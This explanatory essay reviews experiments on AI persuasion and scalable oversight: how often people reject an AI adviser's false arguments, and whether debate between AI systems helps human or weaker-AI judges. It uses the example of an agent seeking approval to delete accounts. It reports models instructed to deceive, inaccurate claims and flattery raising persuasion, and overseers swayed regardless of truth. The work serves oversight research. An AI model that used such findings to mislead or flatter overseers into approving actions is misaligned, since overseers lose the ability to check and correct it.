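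### A reader who cannot walk away

An overseer's job requires her to engage with the AI's argument. The manager opens the memo because the agent can't delete the accounts until she decides, so she is in much the same position as Kalla's participants in the open conversation. The case for caution about AI persuasion is good for elections, but it rests mostly on people's freedom to ignore the argument, and an overseer can't ignore it and still do her job.

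Inattention also affects overseers differently from voters. A voter who ignores a chatbot keeps his opinion, but an overseer with thirty memos to get through may stop reading closely and approve them without the agent having to persuade her.

The effects fade, but that doesn't help the manager much either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That drop matters a good deal for an election held months after a conversation. But the manager may approve the deletion within minutes, and she can't recover the records if she has doubts months later.

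The manager's knowledge may give her an advantage. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points for those at the 75th percentile of knowledge compared with 7.0 for those at the 25th. But these participants were members of the public discussing national policy that none of them had written, whereas the manager wrote the instruction herself and may remember clearly that she meant only the labelled accounts.

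The choice of topics seriously limits how far these results apply to interpretation. Nearly all the topics were political or charitable, and on those someone without a settled opinion can reasonably move several points after learning new facts. Whether "test accounts" includes unlabelled ones depends partly on facts the agent can supply in bulk, such as who created each account, and partly on what the words and their author meant. None of these experiments tested whether an AI system has the same advantage on questions of meaning.

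They also measured how far strangers' views moved, not whether an argument succeeded against an overseer's scrutiny. The AI systems and the debaters argued with each other only in the coached debaters' practice sessions. Otherwise they spoke to different strangers, and the AI moved its strangers further. An overseer has to find the flaw in an argument rather than win over an audience, and plenty of people who would lose a debate can do that. An average shift of 13 points also doesn't show how often she would go from rejecting a reading to accepting it, or whether she would do so less often when the reading was wrong.

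Some evidence suggests that people scrutinise an AI's arguments less than a person's. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with an AI that some of them believed was a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and, as a result, changed their minds more. Many people saw little point in trying to change an AI's position because they thought it was fixed. An overseer has a better reason to object, since she is deciding whether to approve the reading and doesn't need the agent to concede anything. But she may have the same habit, which would weaken the questioning that the persuasion test relies on.

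### Courts, lawyers and AI reviewers

Trained legal readers might be harder to persuade than survey participants, but there seems to be no 2026 experiment on whether an AI advocate can persuade a court. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Moskovitz (2026), an appellate lawyer, gives the opinion that AI can produce well-researched, logically organised briefs, but that experienced lawyers are still more persuasive and better anticipate the human factors in a court's decision. This opinion is not based on a blind comparison.

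Researchers have tested AI models as judges of legal arguments, which is relevant where the overseer is itself a weaker AI system. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models competing arguments on hard legal questions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, on which experts are likely to disagree. Advocates' arguments could sway the models. According to the paper, some of this is desirable because a legal decision-maker ought to yield to a compelling argument, but one who yields too readily is merely impressionable.

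The nearest evidence on trained human reviewers concerns teaching. Stanford University (2026) reported an experiment led by the law professor Julian Nyarko, in which 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 of the kind of questions students ask about contract law. They then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in three out of four of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, against 12% of their colleagues'.

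Legal training evidently doesn't stop people from finding AI-written legal reasoning appealing. But the AI was trying to help a student and hadn't been asked to defend a doubtful reading to a sceptical professor. The professors may have preferred its answers because those answers were better, which is how an overseer should choose. Contract law often has no agreed right answer, so the experiment had no ground truth for checking whether the professors had judged well or been swayed by good prose.

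## Do people reject an AI's argument when it is wrong?

People often fail to reject an AI's wrong argument, particularly when they were unsure of the answer to begin with. The best measurements come from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned an AI adviser an answer that they knew to be true or false, and the adviser tried to persuade people of it. Each person heard only from the adviser, much like an overseer reading an interpreter's defence of its own interpretation. Because the advisers argued for both true and false answers, these experiments provide the two rates in the likelihood ratio, which experiments on political opinions can't do.

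### Questions people were unsure about

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. For each question, they chose between two answers and rated their confidence. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the boat into the pool. It goes down. On average, the students got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

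Each student then discussed five of the questions by text with GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it to persuade the student of the assigned answer and allowed it to lie. They told the students only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they could see the adviser's track record. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been especially unsure about.

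The AI won 76% of the students' fifth conversations when its answer was true and 82% when its answer was false, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before those conversations, 51% of the students had the right answer. Afterwards 47% did, but their average confidence had risen from 21% to 76%.

These rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.93. If an overseer judged arguments as these students did and started out 50% confident that a reading was right, her confidence should be 48% after the argument persuaded her. The sample was small, with about 60 conversations on each side, but by a rough calculation the upper end of the margin of error is a ratio of about 1.1, which would raise her confidence only to 53%.

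Students were easily swayed on the fifth question because Jones and colleagues chose one that each student was unsure about, so that any persuasion would be easy to detect. They estimate that about 40% of the students would have switched answers by chance.

### Questions people were confident about

People judged the adviser's answers better when they had been confident in their own. The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students, but nobody told them the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, true answers again had no advantage over false ones. The first conversation, however, was about a question the student had answered confidently. When the adviser disagreed with the student in that conversation, it succeeded 88% of the time with true answers and 54% with false ones.

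In the third experiment, with 420 students, some received only a one-line statement of the adviser's answer and couldn't discuss it. Among students who got no feedback, the adviser that could converse won 81% of its early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The one-line statements succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false, so the true answers evidently didn't win in conversation just because they sounded more plausible. Jones and colleagues suggest that a conversation tests a position and can expose the contradictions in a false one.

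In a pooled analysis of the AI conversations from all four experiments, the truth advantage grew with confidence. People who were 50% sure of their own answer gave in to an estimated 83% of true arguments against it and 82% of false ones. For people who were 90% sure, the figures were 77% and 60%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Confidence therefore protected people mainly when they were right, presumably because it reflected some real knowledge. Participants were 90% sure of only about a fifth of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

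Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. Those who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### Human advisers and honest mistakes

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. The people they advised were initially about 90% sure of their answers and learned the correct answer after each conversation. Conversations ended in agreement 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with human advisers, including those in which the two sides agreed from the start.

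The table compares the results of the fifth conversations with two from the earlier experiments. The last column again starts from an assumed even chance that the answer is right.

| Adviser and question | Persuades when right | Persuades when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right if it persuades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, participants unsure | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 48% |
| GPT-4.5, participants confident, no feedback | 81% | 48% | 1.69 | 63% |
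| GPT-5, participants confident | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Human, participants confident | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |

GPT-5's truth advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, while the human advisers' was clear. But the difference between the two could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that people are worse at rejecting false arguments from an AI than from a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be worse at this because the AI is more persuasive, and they cite an earlier experiment in which more skilled AI consultants had a weaker truth advantage.

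Much of the human truth advantage came from people arguing for something they hadn't believed. Human advisers had answered the questions themselves before receiving their assignments. When assigned an answer they had rejected, they succeeded 74% of the time if it was true and 26% if it was false. When assigned the answer they had chosen, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false, a difference that may be due to chance. The second case is closer to an interpreter sincerely defending its own reading, and its likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. People seem to be poor at defending what they think is false, but that can't help an overseer catch a mistake the adviser sincerely believes.

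AI advisers sometimes revealed more openly that their assigned answer was false, by abandoning it. They did this in 8% of conversations where the answer was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Nearly half of these concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The adviser had to argue that the starter would reach half its day-ten size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine, and it gave up more than half the time.

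GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had already dropped the questions that caused the most concessions, but even on the remaining ones, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer. When conversations that ended in a concession are excluded, the overall truth advantage for AI advisers falls just short of significance, although the link with confidence remains. An overseer who expects a model to concede a bad argument under questioning may therefore be relying on behavior that newer models no longer show. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's answer to a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it harder.

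### Trust with and without feedback

An overseer who can't judge individual arguments might still learn from experience which interpreters to believe. The students in these experiments did so only when they were told the correct answers. In the first experiment, with this feedback, an adviser that had been right four times in a row won 95% of the fifth conversations, and one that had been wrong four times won 61%. In the second experiment, without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

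The third experiment assigned feedback at random and made the fifth conversation much harder for the adviser, which had to argue against the correct answer that the student was most sure of. Students' confidence in that answer averaged 95%. The unreliable adviser had argued for a false answer in every earlier conversation. Among students who had received feedback, it talked 21% out of the correct answer, while a previously reliable adviser did so with 67%. Without feedback, the unreliable adviser succeeded 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that may be due to chance.

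The students had resisted some of the adviser's earlier false arguments, but they didn't come to distrust it. Jones and colleagues think the students may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The students' behavior also didn't always match what they said about the adviser. In the first experiment, 61% of those with the consistently wrong adviser followed it in the fifth conversation, but in the survey afterwards that group rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average.

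The participants also couldn't tell why the AI adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the adviser to argue for false answers. An overseer would need to respond differently in each case. If her interpreter makes honest mistakes, she can focus her checks on the tasks it does badly, but if it is misleading her, it may be wrong wherever that suits its goals.

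Participants' trust in the AI advisers started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any track record. A mixed record lowered its success rate, and there was only weak evidence that a good record raised it. Human advisers started with a 50% success rate, which did not rise after they had been right.

These experiments involved five short conversations in one sitting, and nobody earned money for correct answers, so people might learn more from months of use or when more is at stake. They might also learn less in practice, because the experiments gave immediate feedback from an unquestioned authority. The manager in the test-accounts example may learn of a wrong deletion only when an angry customer complains a few weeks later. If the agent's reading is too narrow and it leaves some test accounts undeleted,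 she may never find out.

### Facts, false claims and flattery

A more hopeful view is that true positions have an advantage in discussion, so people's beliefs tend towards the truth in the end. Jones and colleagues associate this view with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, citing his *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). One reason to expect this is that a false position is harder to defend, because it leads more easily to contradictions or rests on faulty reasoning that a listener can detect.

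Experiments with accurate AI arguments give this view some support. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo discuss the evidence with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20%, even though, according to influential theories, such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the effect occurs whether or not people realise they are talking to an AI.

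These studies measure only how well an AI persuades when it is right. A likelihood ratio would also require measuring how well the same AI persuades people to believe conspiracy theories. Later experiments by the same team give an indirect reason for optimism, because the AI was much less persuasive when it had to argue without facts. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, true claims should be easier to argue for, because more real facts support them. But this holds only if the AI sticks to real facts or the reader can spot the invented ones.

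In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 claims that AI models made while arguing about British politics. Its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight instructions was to concentrate on facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

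Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasiveness and not its cause. Models persuaded people by making many claims, and a model that has to make many claims may get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Political positions also have no ground truth, so none of these figures measures a truth advantage. Still, readers evidently didn't penalise false claims enough to cancel the benefit of making more claims.

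On the reasoning questions, false claims would have been a strong sign that an AI adviser was arguing for a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues had a model label the contents of all 3,563 conversations. The advisers made a false statement in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer and in 7% of those in which they argued for a true one. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most participants apparently couldn't inspect these reasons well enough to reject them. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. GPT-5 repeatedly exaggerated the height of Mount Everest at that scale, even when it was defending the right answer, and few people would notice the error without doing the calculation.

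Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. When an adviser flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning the conversation were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how the participant opened. Flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may not be the cause. GPT-5 also flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive. Arguments for true answers used mathematics and appeals to general principles more often, but these strategies didn't predict success. A participant who gave more weight to the mathematics and less to the compliments would probably have judged better.

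### Arguing back

If conversation exposes false positions, it matters how hard people argue back. Tomaino found that people argue back less with an AI than with a person, and are more easily persuaded as a result. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino explains that rebutting an argument makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens their original opinion.

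The effect depends on what people think their task is. Participants who were told that the AI could change its mind, or who were given the goal of persuading it, argued more, and the AI lost some of its extra persuasiveness. An overseer might get the same protection by using a review to try to change the agent's reading instead of to decide whether to accept it.

It isn't clear that this would make her more accurate. Tomaino's experiments used matters of opinion, so they can't show whether people who argue back reject more wrong claims than right ones. Thinking up reasons for an existing view would protect it whether or not it was correct. That helps the manager if she remembers correctly what she meant by "test accounts", but hurts her if she has forgotten that her staff often leave the label off.

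When participants received a one-way message, like a written memo, believing it came from an AI no longer made it more persuasive than believing it came from a person. But in the experiments on reasoning questions, the truth advantage appeared in conversations but not in one-line statements. A memo is somewhere in between, since it gives reasons but the reader can't ask a follow-up question that might expose a contradiction.

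People may also be less wary of an AI's argument because of what they assume about AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research in which people were more open to hearing opposing policy positions from an AI than from a person. The researchers had expected this because people think of AI as unbiased and not trying to persuade them. An agent that has written a memo to get its interpretation approved doesn't fit that description.

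### Why the results differ

The experiment that seems most favourable to human judgement had better-informed participants and paid them for correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for successful persuasion. For each question, the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time, and when it argued for the wrong answer, they chose that 46% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%.

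Claude's likelihood ratio here is about 1.9, twice that of GPT-4.5 with the unsure students. But these figures include people who would have given the answer the AI argued for anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so they would have matched the assigned answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, a ratio of about 2.4. A person's agreement with Claude was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right than her own unaided choice. Claude raised accuracy to 82% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for wrong ones, and the average of the two is slightly below the accuracy of people working alone.

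Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 3 percentage points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues point out that people who already get 70% right have less room to improve than to get worse, so the larger lead for wrong answers doesn't prove that AI is especially good at misleading people.

More encouragingly, people followed Claude's wrong advice less as the quiz went on, and its right advice about as much as before. Once people had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude less afterwards, 60% of the time instead of 73%. Some of these people may have been harder to persuade all along, but there was no such drop with human persuaders. The students who got no feedback in Jones and colleagues' study showed no similar change. Being paid for correct answers may have made people more alert to bad advice, and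 knowing more may have given them more chances to notice it.

Knowledge probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. A student who is unsure about the canoe has almost nothing to test the adviser's argument against, so a fluent explanation persuades her equally well whether it is right or wrong. A student who is confident and right can compare the argument with something she knows. The conspiracy believers were confident but wrong, and the AI had real evidence to show them. Their case matches the pooled results on reasoning questions, where people who were confident and wrong were still fairly easy to correct.

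People may simply be more stubborn on social issues. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on such issues, and *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that convictions tended to persist even after repeated AI arguments. But stubborn people resist true arguments as well as false ones, so they are not necessarily better at telling the two apart.

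None of these rates will transfer neatly to a new task. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. The tests' rankings of the models agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 means the same order. Agreement seemed to depend more on the task than on how the test scored persuasion.

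A single instruction can raise both kinds of question. The manager has a fair chance of catching the agent if it misdescribes her purpose, but she is unlikely to know whether a particular dormant account belongs to a customer. Unless she looks the account up, a false argument about it may persuade her as easily as a true one.

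## Does hearing an opposing AI help the overseer find the truth?

People tend to judge a disputed answer more accurately after reading arguments from two opposing AI systems than from one alone. The benefit is largest when the second system can show the judge something she couldn't have found herself, and it can disappear when she already has everything she needs. Results are much less consistent when the judges are AI models.

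### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions whose answers people can't find or check unaided. Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and that agent wins while the other loses.

In one example, two agents debate where a person should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both agents have made their best points, the judge doesn't need a full list of each place's merits. She only has to settle the last point in dispute, which may be easy to judge.

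The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Where it is true, an agent that wants to win does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose a lie.

They support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. They replace the person with a simple program, H, which can do only quick calculations and outputs 1 when it accepts. With one AI arguing, the program accepts if some argument x passes its check. With an opponent, the first AI has to find an x that survives every possible reply y:

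there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". A single advocate can lead the program to correct answers on problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. Perfect debaters with enough turns could do the same for problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger.

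Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question she couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion. She must also state how many fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two figures is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, identifies a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

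This works because Bob always knows which half is wrong and because the last check is reliable. In an ordinary argument, Bob may not find the flaw, and the judge may get the last check wrong. Irving and colleagues worried in particular that people would accept a false statement that fit their existing beliefs.

They also required that debaters be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. In a small test, they used images of handwritten digits and an image-recognition model as the judge. The model identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them, and the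 liar had to name its digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

### Stories the judges could not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the first strong evidence that debate between language models helps a judge find the right answer. The questions were about science-fiction stories several thousand words long, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The AI advocates had the whole story, while the judges saw only what the advocates quoted or told them. An earlier study of the same task had found no benefit from AI debaters.

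Without help, people who hadn't read the stories chose the right answer 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. They reached 78% with one consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time, and 88% with two debaters. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions. Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the stories to score at least 89%, so debate nearly made up for not having read them.

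If the judges were equally accurate whichever answer was right, 88% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7 (88 divided by 12). A ratio of 7 would raise an overseer's confidence in an answer from 50% to 88%. No single adviser in the experiments on reasoning questions came close to that ratio, and even the human advisers reached only about 2, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

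Two rules helped the judges. First, a program marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Second, each debater could use at most 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so three rounds totalled at most 900 words in either format. The limit mattered because the AI judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. It also removed an advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found in AI persuaders, which is supplying more information faster than a person can.

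The quotations may have mattered more than the arguments. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the AI judges became less accurate, because advocates of wrong answers could make things up. When they left only the quotations, the judges became much more accurate than they had been with both, so the advocates' arguments on balance helped the wrong side. The researchers didn't run this comparison with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

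This is awkward for the persuasion test, which credits a reading for the argument that supports it. In this experiment, the useful part of the argument was the part a simple program could confirm.

Khan and colleagues also read through every case in which a person had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending a wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have refuted it. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and received none, she couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. In a debate, an opponent with access to the same story has every reason to quote the missing passage. Most failed debates involved an honest debater who had chosen its quotations badly, a problem that better debaters could presumably fix.

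Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript. Their confidence did help indicate which verdicts were right. Judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on about two thirds of the debate questions, and they got 94% of those right.

### Why persuasiveness helped in one format and hurt in the other

Khan and colleagues studied what happens as AI systems get better at arguing. They measured persuasiveness by win rate, which is how often the judge picks the answer a model is defending. This can be measured without knowing which answer is right. Each model argued both sides of every question, so that none benefited from drawing the easier side. The researchers then ran a tournament among 20 debaters and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

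Researchers made an advocate more persuasive by having it write up to 32 versions of each argument and having a second model pick the one most likely to win the judge over. Nothing in this procedure rewarded truth. Even so, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants left judges less accurate.

Part of the difference is simple arithmetic. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge with probability *a* when its answer is right and *b* when it is wrong, and each happens half the time. Then:

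accuracy = 50% + (a − b) ÷ 2

A consultant that always persuades the judge, whether it is right or wrong, leaves her with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. If it wins 90% of the time overall, her accuracy can be 60% at best, which happens when it wins every time it is right and 80% of the time it is wrong. Enough persuasive power therefore ruins consultancy, whatever the consultant's intentions. Debate doesn't have this limit. When two copies of the same model argue, one of them always loses, so they win half their debates on average however skilled they become, and the judge can still be right every time.

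That explains why debate *could* improve with skill but not why it did. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended right answers. Their more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations. A story probably contains more good passages supporting the right answer than the wrong one, so a debater that gets better at finding passages gains more when it is right.

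Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultant models' training had already made them good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Selecting for persuasiveness would then have mostly strengthened their arguments for wrong answers, because those had more room to improve and selection gave the consultant a chance to try deceptive approaches. The same training might make debate look more effective than it is. These models tended to be honest and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that set out to deceive.

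### When the judge can see everything

Advocates who can read the story are obviously useful to an overseer who can't. But an AI interpreter may also be better than its overseer at reasoning from facts they both have. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four AI models of varying ability served as judges. In three tasks, only the advocates could see an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and college-level science, the advocates and judges had the same information.

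Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks. But consultancy is a weak comparison, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time and a judge might do better by ignoring it. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had the judges answer alone. On the hidden-article tasks, debate beat unaided answers for every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the article worked better still. Without hidden information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. It helped one mid-strength judge and made no clear difference to another. On the text-only questions, the weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better alone.

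Stronger debaters also improved judges' accuracy only modestly, and less than in the story experiment. On the text-only questions without hidden information, the advantage of defending the right answer didn't clearly grow with debaters' skill.

Kenton and colleagues also studied an AI defending the answer it actually favours, as the test-accounts agent does, by selecting existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given itself. The model's own answers had been right on 84% of the text-only questions without hidden information. Judges were as convinced by a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer as by one that had chosen a right one. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so a judge's agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right beyond the model's own accuracy.

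With an opponent present, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices. They also rejected somewhat more of the right ones, so overall accuracy didn't improve. On the hidden-article tasks, accuracy was lower than with a consultant, because the consultant was usually correct and judges who believed it were therefore usually correct too.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the manager's agent is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without an opponent, she accepts 90% of its readings whether they are right or wrong, so she approves 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. With an opponent, she accepts 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, so she approves 64 right ones and 10 wrong ones. She decides correctly in 74 cases either way. But approving a wrong reading does more harm here than rejecting a right one, so she is better off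 with the opponent.

### People with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong opinions, whereas judges in the story experiment had no opinion about a story they hadn't read. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, and asked them to judge specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Holding mainstream views didn't guarantee a right answer on claims such as "homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones". GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultants, and could cite reference sources.

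Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate's lead over consultancy was about 15 points among people with mainstream views. Both formats helped sceptics, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also report that when a consultant contradicted people's first answer, 75% switched if the consultant was right and 51% abandoned a correct answer if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, similar to the figures for confident people facing a single adviser on reasoning questions.

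Debate seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Depending on how confident they were at the start, between 27% and 41% of people who started out right ended up wrong after a consultancy, compared with 12% to 20% after a debate. Debate had no clear advantage in correcting people who started out wrong. An overseer who already holds the right view of an instruction may therefore gain more from a second AI than one who has misunderstood the facts.

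The most recent experiment with people used a stronger model and hid nothing from the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on developments in science and technology that few were likely to know well. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again.

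Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, with 51.3% right before it and 48.8% after.

The gain is statistically significant, but the groups started with different scores. People in the debate group began below chance, so they had more room to improve, and some would probably have moved back towards 50% on a second attempt anyway. Two other groups, which read a debate and then discussed it with others, rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Judging by the percentages, the debate and consultancy groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. Scores rose in every group that read a debate, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

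Even 57.6% accuracy is a poor basis for approving anything, since it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Carro and colleagues found that verdicts held with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. They also found that pooling several people's answers by majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and that giving confident people's votes more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. The voting results are a reanalysis of the same people's answers, so they aren't independent evidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before deciding did not improve accuracy.

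AI judges responded very differently to debate. Among those given no instructions about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues point out that the stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could teach them little and could easily confuse them.

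### A critic who knows more than the judge

The results for AI judges are mixed, which raises the question of what an opponent has to contribute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most specific answer so far. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and its judges could see both the problem and the proposed solution.

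Their format is also closer to an overseer's situation than the earlier ones. One model, the proposer, writes and defends its own solution. A second model, the critic, may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither model has to defend an answer it rejects, so the comparison is fairer to consultancy.

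Adding a critic helped in three of five model combinations, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions. The critic had no detectable effect in the other two combinations.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is alone. The judge also has to check the critic's claims, for example by running through the counterexample the critic offers. In the three successful combinations, the judges did such checking in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from full debates. In the two unsuccessful ones, the judges checked less once a critic was present. One judge's rate of checking fell from 82% to 31%, and that judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were a witness's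 testimony. The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five combinations and the two conditions held or failed together in each.

Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced false positives. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often, while the rate at which they rejected right ones hardly changed. This is a better trade-off than Kenton and colleagues' judges got, and it is the improvement an overseer most needs, because an interpreter's confident defence tends to make overseers accept wrong solutions.

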